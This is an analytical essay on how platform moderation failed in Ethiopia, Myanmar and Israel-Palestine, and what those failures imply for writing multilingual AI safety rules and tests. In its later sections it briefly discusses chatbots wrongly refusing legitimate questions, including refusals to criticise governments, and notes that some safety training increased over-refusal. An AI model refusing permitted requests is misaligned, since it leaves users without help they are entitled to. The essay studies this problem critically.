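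The best direct study of this problem is a peer-reviewed paper presented at the 2025 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. Its researchers spent four months labelling 340 posts about the Tigray war from X, formerly Twitter, drawn from a collection of 5.5 million. They examined what expertise the work requires, why experts disagree about what is harmful and how best to resolve those disagreements. DAIR presents language skill as clearly necessary and asks what else moderators need. According to allAfrica, the researchers found that platforms neglect "in-depth familiarity with dialects, cultural practices, and broader social contexts".

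Four months is a long time for 340 posts. Former reviewers of Burmese posts described making a thousand decisions a day, and at that rate one person would review all 340 in less than three hours of an eight-hour shift. At that speed, reviewers have no time to look up a local event or discuss a disputed word.

DAIR describes the war as a genocide against Tigrayans and the posts as "genocidal content", and people who reject that description might label some posts differently. The study covered posts on X, so it can't show how often Facebook's reviewers were wrong.

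Data & Society's *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* contrasts moderating incitement with moderating adult content, which reviewers can usually recognise without local knowledge. Recognising incitement in a country with many ethnic groups takes cultural and political expertise, yet companies often outsource both jobs to the same kind of contractor. Outsourcing also affects the reviewers. Former Facebook moderators in Kenya have accused Meta and its contractors of human trafficking, unfair dismissal and poor working conditions. In February 2026, a court postponed its rulings in two of their cases, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

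Some fluent reviewers may also be biased. People fought this war largely along ethnic lines, and a reviewer who reads Amharic or Tigrinya well may have relatives in danger. Such a reviewer may notice threats against their own group more readily than threats against another. Nobody outside Facebook has been able to check its Ethiopian reviewers' decisions by ethnic group, so there is no independent evidence of whether they showed this bias.

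Asking several people to judge each post helps only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority will be right about 90% of the time. If all three share the same political assumptions and always make the same errors, they will still be right only 80% of the time, but they will agree on every post, and the company could mistake that agreement for accuracy. A politically mixed panel would disagree more often, and the company would need someone with the knowledge and authority to settle disputes.

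### The case in Nairobi

A lawsuit in Kenya may test some of these explanations. In autumn 2021, Facebook posts identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, as Tigrayan and alleged he had links to the TPLF. Commenters called him a snake, and some urged people to act quickly. On 3 November, about three weeks after the first post, men followed him home and shot him dead. His son, Abrham Meareg, says he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove the posts, which included photographs of his father and the family's address, according to Antena 3's *Meta plătește 18 miliarde de dolari în SUA, dar scapă de răspundere*.

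Abrham Meareg sued Meta in December 2022 together with Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian legal adviser at Amnesty International, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that works on constitutional law. Tekle, who lives in Kenya, says that Facebook posts falsely called him a TPLF agent and that he can't safely return to Ethiopia.

The claimants' main accusations are that Meta failed to remove dangerous posts, that its software recommended such posts to users, and that it treated users in Africa worse than users elsewhere. They want a fund of $2.4 billion for victims of hate and violence incited on Facebook, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*.

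The case is in Kenya because a contractor's reviewers in Nairobi moderated posts from much of sub-Saharan Africa, including Ethiopia. An organisation supporting the claimants told the court that this centre handled posts in Amharic and failed to remove those that Abrham Meareg had reported. If that is true, a complete lack of Amharic speakers can't explain the failure. The reviewers may have misread the political danger, followed rules that didn't cover it, or never seen the reports. No court has yet decided whether any of these happened.

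Meta asked the High Court to dismiss the case without a trial. It argued that it is an American company with no employees in Kenya, that its contractor there had stopped reviewing content in March 2023, and that the events took place in Ethiopia, where the Kenyan constitution does not apply. It also pointed to Facebook's terms of service, which require users to bring disputes in California. The claimants replied that reviewers had been working in Nairobi at the relevant time, and that their case was about fundamental rights, not a broken contract.

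On 3 April 2025 the High Court of Kenya refused to dismiss *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025). The judge held that moderators' acts or omissions in Kenya could affect human rights in other countries, and that Kenyan courts could consider such a claim. He asked the Chief Justice to appoint a bench of at least three judges to consider questions including whether Meta's software is intentionally biased between regions. The ruling allows the claimants to argue their case but doesn't establish that Meta did anything wrong.

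The case had not gone to trial by September 2026, though Arab48 reported that hearings could start in 2027. The claimants have since applied to add new evidence, and the court was due to hear Meta's objections on 12 November 2026. Gathimba writes that the truce in Tigray had collapsed by then.

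## What follows for rules written from one language and culture

Facebook wrote its rules in English first, employed few people who could read Burmese or Amharic, and learned of many failures from outsiders after violence had begun. AI developers share some of these habits. Most open safety datasets are in English, few languages have enough raters, and much independent testing happens after a model is already in use. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies and so has little reason to exaggerate the problem, wrote in July 2026 that safety training "rarely occurs in non-English languages". It also wrote that most multilingual safety tests cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

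The moderation record is only a partial guide to how chatbots will behave, because training a chatbot differs from moderating posts. Some of the differences make the problem easier and others make it harder.

### How far the comparison with moderation holds

A content reviewer has only a few options, such as removing a post or leaving it up. A chatbot has more because it writes its own reply. If a Nigerian user wants help with a message containing "aboki", the chatbot can ask who will read it, or explain that the word can be an insult in the south. But writing the reply also makes it harder for the developer to disclaim responsibility. BSR's argument that Facebook was only linked to the harm in Myanmar depended on users having written the posts, so it doesn't apply to a company whose own model writes a threat in Burmese.

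A model handles far more languages than any review team, and safety training in some languages can improve its behaviour in others. Faulty rules can carry over in the same way. If English examples teach a model that a religious word signals extremism, the model may treat the word that way in Arabic, Urdu and Malay too.

Amnesty's main charge against Facebook was that its software promoted hateful posts. Nothing promotes the answers in a private chat, and a bad one reaches only one person unless that person publishes it. However, the model may give similar answers to thousands of people without anyone else seeing them. Activists and journalists built much of their case on Myanmar from posts they could find on the site, but they can't search other people's chats for bad answers in Tigrinya.

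The moderation record thus helps explain how mistakes get into rules and why they stay there, but it is a poor guide to how much damage a chatbot could do. Developers can also avoid late testing more easily with a chatbot, because they can run the same requests in dozens of languages before release, although finding people to check the answers takes longer.

### The word "shaheed"

Many of the worst posts in Myanmar broke Facebook's existing rules. In two later cases, Meta's rules were part of the problem.

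In February 2023 Meta asked the Oversight Board whether it should keep removing posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed" to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals. Meta counted every such use as praise, reasoning that people usually translate the word as "martyr", which has positive connotations in English. Meta thought the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

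Arabic speakers also use "shaheed" for people who die serving their country, or unexpectedly in political violence or natural disasters. In some Muslim communities it is a personal name. Meta could remove a newspaper's post for using the word to report a militant's death, because it didn't apply its usual exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. The company admitted that it might be removing a significant amount of speech that wasn't meant as praise. In March 2024 the Oversight Board concluded that Meta treated the word "always and only" as the English "martyr", and recommended ending the blanket ban.

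The main fault was in an example, the instruction that "shaheed" always counts as praise, and the missing exceptions made it worse. The underlying norm, that Meta's platforms shouldn't help people glorify terrorists, was sound, and the Board kept it. Changing the general wording hadn't solved the problem. In December 2023 Meta replaced its ban on "praise" with bans on "glorification" and "unclear references", but still refused to apply the exceptions to "shaheed". A reviewer who spoke perfect Arabic and followed every instruction would still have removed the newspaper's post. The "kalar" case was different because Facebook removed harmless posts that its stated policy allowed.

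The Board proposed allowing the word unless the post broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to use or carry one (or advocacy of doing so), or a reference to an event on Meta's list. CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism online, warned in *Meta's Oversight Board Loosens Policy Regulating Glorification of Violence* (2024) that this could let through content that promotes terrorism. It asked Meta to put more resources into enforcing its other rules.

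Meta had suggested six signals, so it tested the narrower list on real posts. According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed" (شهيد)*, the first results suggested that three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting too much speech. In July 2024, about four years after it began reconsidering its rule on the word in 2020, the company promised to adopt the change in full. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much praise of terrorists the new rule would miss. Meta also declined to publish the accuracy of its classifiers by language.

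Translating a safety dataset could accidentally repeat this mistake. Suppose an English dataset labels as harmful a sentence that calls a bomber a "martyr". A machine translation into Arabic may well use "shaheed" and will keep the label. Enough examples like this could teach a guard model to flag "shaheed" wherever it appears.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

The second case concerns Meta's moderation during an outbreak of violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. The Oversight Board recommended an independent review of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, and BSR carried it out. BSR's 2022 report found that Meta wrongly removed content and missed rule-breaking content in both languages, but that it wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic and missed more rule-breaking content in Hebrew.

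Arabic speakers suffered more wrongful removals than Hebrew speakers, even though Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic and none in Hebrew. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the preceding weeks. On peak days, caseloads rose as much as tenfold. Some Arabic posts may have gone to reviewers who didn't know the Palestinian dialect, and those reviewers' mistakes probably also entered the classifier's training data.

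Meta's list of dangerous organisations incorporated US terrorist designations, which according to BSR focus disproportionately on people and groups that identify as Muslim. The list included Hamas, which governed Gaza, and Meta's rule against praising listed groups had no exception for their work in government. Someone in Gaza could therefore break the rule by praising Hamas for repairing a road.

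In a smaller mistake, a contractor's employee added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while copying names from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade. Meta then hid the hashtag from search results, which affected a very large number of posts. People widely used the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites.

These failures need different repairs:

| Failure | Part at fault | Repair |
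|---|---|---|
| "Shaheed" always counted as praise | Example | Replace the instruction about the word |
| News reports using "shaheed" had no exception | Wording | Extend the existing exceptions |
| #AlAqsa hidden from search | Example | Check additions to the block list |
| No exception for praising Hamas as a government | Norm, drawn partly from US law | Decide whether such praise should be allowed |
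| Hebrew incitement left up | Enforcement | Build a classifier and hire reviewers |
| Palestinian Arabic misread | Enforcement | Send posts to people who know the dialect |

BSR found no evidence that Meta intended to favour either side, but found that the company's policies and practices had unequal effects. It couldn't say how large the imbalance was, because nobody had figures for how much content in each language broke the rules. Errors per user also depend on what people post. If one group posts twice as often about armed organisations, the same error rate will produce twice as many wrongful removals per person. Meta supplied the data and BSR didn't publish them, so outsiders can't correct for differences in what each group posts.

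Meta (2022) replied that it had since launched a Hebrew classifier. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta struggles with content moderation mostly in Hebrew* reports that internal documents contain no measure of "policy precision" for Hebrew, although Meta says it checks accuracy in Hebrew in several ways. In the documents, Meta also reportedly told reviewers to remove "boycott Jewish shops" and "boycott Muslim shops" but to allow "boycott Arab stores". More fluent reviewers would apply that distinction more consistently without making it fairer.

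### What OpenAI's specification leaves open

Anyone writing an AI specification has to decide what stays the same everywhere and what can vary. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) starts with limits for all uses of OpenAI's models, including bans on facilitating genocide, torture, persecution and mass surveillance. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, localisation "should never override any principles above the 'guideline' level", except to comply with the law. Guidelines are the lowest level of rule, and context alone can override them. For example, the model can drop the guideline against swearing if a user asks it to talk like a pirate. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to respect the limit on localisation, but doesn't require them to.

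These quotations come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which OpenAI revised that December to add principles for users under 18 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says localisation can affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, the answer will tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses local curricula.

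This approach works well for a history question, because a student should get the same account of a massacre in any country. It is less helpful with a word like "shaheed", because whether the word praises someone depends on how people use it. The answer involves more than tone, but it can differ between settings.

The legal exception is harder to judge. Telling users that an answer is missing is more honest than silently refusing, but they still don't get the answer. The exception also doesn't settle whose law applies when someone in Brisbane writes about Saudi Arabia. The Oversight Board's audit of refusals to criticise governments raised this question.

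OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that dozens of people have contributed text to the Spec and that any employee can propose changes. The Spec has relatively few examples, mostly about hard cases, so each one matters. In one, a user asks for a tobacco company's business plan, and the model should help rather than first demand an ethical justification. The example is meant to discourage lecturing, but it also treats selling tobacco as an ordinary business, which people in some countries might dispute. According to OpenAI, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethical questions. If so, a future model may understand Amharic much better, but that wouldn't bring people closer to agreeing on which norms the model should follow in Ethiopia.

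### More harm and less help for the same people

In 2021, Arabic speakers had content wrongly removed and were also exposed to incitement that moderation missed. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, argue that speakers of low-resource languages face a similar combination from chatbots, whose answers to them are more often harmful and less useful. Their main figures come from the 2024 study *The Language Barrier*, in which GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 1% of requests in English and about 35% in low-resource languages. It also followed instructions only about 80% of the time in low-resource languages.

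Lucas and colleagues blame the stage of training in which a second model learns which answers raters prefer. They report that in low-resource languages these models choose the preferred answer only 49–50% of the time, no better than chance, so the chatbot gets no useful signal from them. They conclude that chatbots have to learn safety during initial training and that later correction is "structurally ineffective".

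That conclusion is too strong. The ETH Zurich team's later training greatly reduced harmful answers in many languages without relying on a model of raters' preferences, though it sometimes increased over-refusal.

Lucas and colleagues also tested 20 content filters, whose average accuracy was 82.8% in standard American English and 67.1% across 50 other English dialects. Further training on dialect examples cut the overall gap to 0.2 percentage points or less, but the rate of missed harm was still 5.6 to 6.4 points higher for six dialect communities. Lucas and colleagues treat this remaining difference as evidence for their theory, but the result mostly shows how much of the gap further training can close.

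The evidence that chatbots refuse legitimate local questions is weaker. Lucas and colleagues open their paper by claiming that GPT-5 won't help a Javanese-speaking student who asks about Indonesia's mass killings of 1965–66, but the study they cite is older than GPT-5. They acknowledge that their key figures come mainly from that study and need independent replication. There is better evidence that answers are less useful in general. For example, Akinode and colleagues found a large rise in off-target answers in African languages.

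### Four ways to change the rules

The smallest change is to keep one rule and add local examples. This would have fixed most of the "shaheed" problem, and the public could still hold a company to a single standard. People can also produce such examples in large numbers. The Frontier Model Forum describes an exercise by Singapore's technology regulator in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. The exercise didn't test whether training on these examples would help. Local examples also go out of date as insults change, and a model may learn to react to a word without learning why it offends.

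Separate rules for each country make sense where the right answer differs, as with copyright terms or rude gestures. They work less well for offensive language, where Davani and colleagues found that individuals differ much more than countries do. A national rule would therefore be wrong for many people in that country. A developer would also have to decide which country's rule applies, and the language of a request often won't settle that, since Arabic, for example, is spoken in many countries.

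Developers could instead write rules about what a message does. A rule against helping someone isolate a child from her family doesn't need a list of words and makes sense in any language. The Board's solution for "shaheed" partly does this, because it relies on other signs that a post supports violence. But it can be hard to judge what a message does. Meta worried that reviewers couldn't reliably tell whether a post calling an armed man "shaheed" was neutral reporting. Training content filters to make such judgments is also untested. Chatbots may be better suited to these rules than filters that read a single post, since chatbots can use the whole conversation and ask questions.

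Public input from many countries is the only one of these changes that gives people outside the company a say in the norm itself. OpenAI says public feedback has already led to many changes in its specification, but people who volunteer comments on a long English document are unlikely to be typical of users in Ethiopia. Lucas and colleagues want affected communities to help define harm and to have the right to refuse or to forbid commercial use of their data. Such arrangements take time and money. Lucas and colleagues point to Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, where Māori communities kept control of their language data.

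For offensive language, a single rule with examples written by paid local reviewers looks like the best starting point. It addresses the faults behind the "shaheed" ban and the blocked hashtag, and a company can adopt it without first agreeing on a norm for every country. It wouldn't have resolved the dispute over praising Hamas as a government.

### Whose norms, and how many languages

Giving local people more influence can make rules worse. A rule based on majority opinion in Myanmar might have protected the Rohingya even less, given the prejudice BSR heard about there. Lucas and colleagues answer that some harms, such as child sexual abuse material and weapons instructions, need a universal rule, while communities should define local harms such as caste slurs.

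This sets a minimum for what a model must refuse, but not for what it must answer. The proposal also includes measuring false refusals, but it counts a refusal as false only if "a community-defined policy" treats the request as legitimate. If the people who write that policy consider criticism of the king illegitimate, refusing to criticise him will count as correct. A specification therefore also needs a list of requests that a model should answer everywhere, and OpenAI's promise not to change the facts is a start.

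Another objection is that nobody can speak for a whole culture, and the surveys support it. A developer can instead ask people from several groups, including those a word targets, and record where they disagree. The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing disagreement between raters along with the results. When opinion is split, a chatbot can tell the user that some people find a word insulting, but a reviewer still has to decide whether a post containing it stays up.

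No company can hire experts for 7,000 languages. The Frontier Model Forum suggests tiers, with full testing in priority languages, basic testing in others, and a minimum level of safety plus some research for low-resource ones. Tests of deliberate misuse would cover more languages, because an attacker can choose any of them. Lucas and colleagues propose testing 20 to 25 languages, with at least two from each of Joshi and colleagues' six resource classes. Speakers of other languages would have to rely on transfer, which seems to work best between closely related languages.

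Ranking languages mainly by number of speakers would put Tigrinya far down the list, even during a war in Tigray. The Frontier Model Forum therefore also considers regional threats. But a high ranking helps only if it brings staff and tools, as Facebook's record in Ethiopia shows.

### Promises on multilingual testing in 2026

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian organisations signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 (Telecom Live, *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*). One of the two commitments is to strengthen "multilingual and contextual evaluations" (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*). Fortune (2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026, *A Multilingual Paradigm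 for AI Created by All, for All*) call the requirement to test in several languages clear but nonbinding, and credit years of research and advocacy for it.

The Frontier Model Forum followed in July with more practical advice on testing for weapons and cyber risks. It recommends involving native speakers who know the subject, checking LLM judges separately in each language, and reporting results by language and type of harm instead of as one score. In these fields, companies have good reason to keep the test questions secret, so results by language may be all the public can see. For more general harms, the Forum cites AILuminate, a test from the benchmarking group MLCommons that covers English, French and Chinese, with Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese planned.

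Testing in more languages won't expose a mistake in a rule if the answer key contains the same mistake. A model that treated every use of "shaheed" as praise would pass a test built on the same assumption, in Arabic as well as in English. To catch the error, people who know how Arabic speakers use the word would have to help decide which answers count as correct.
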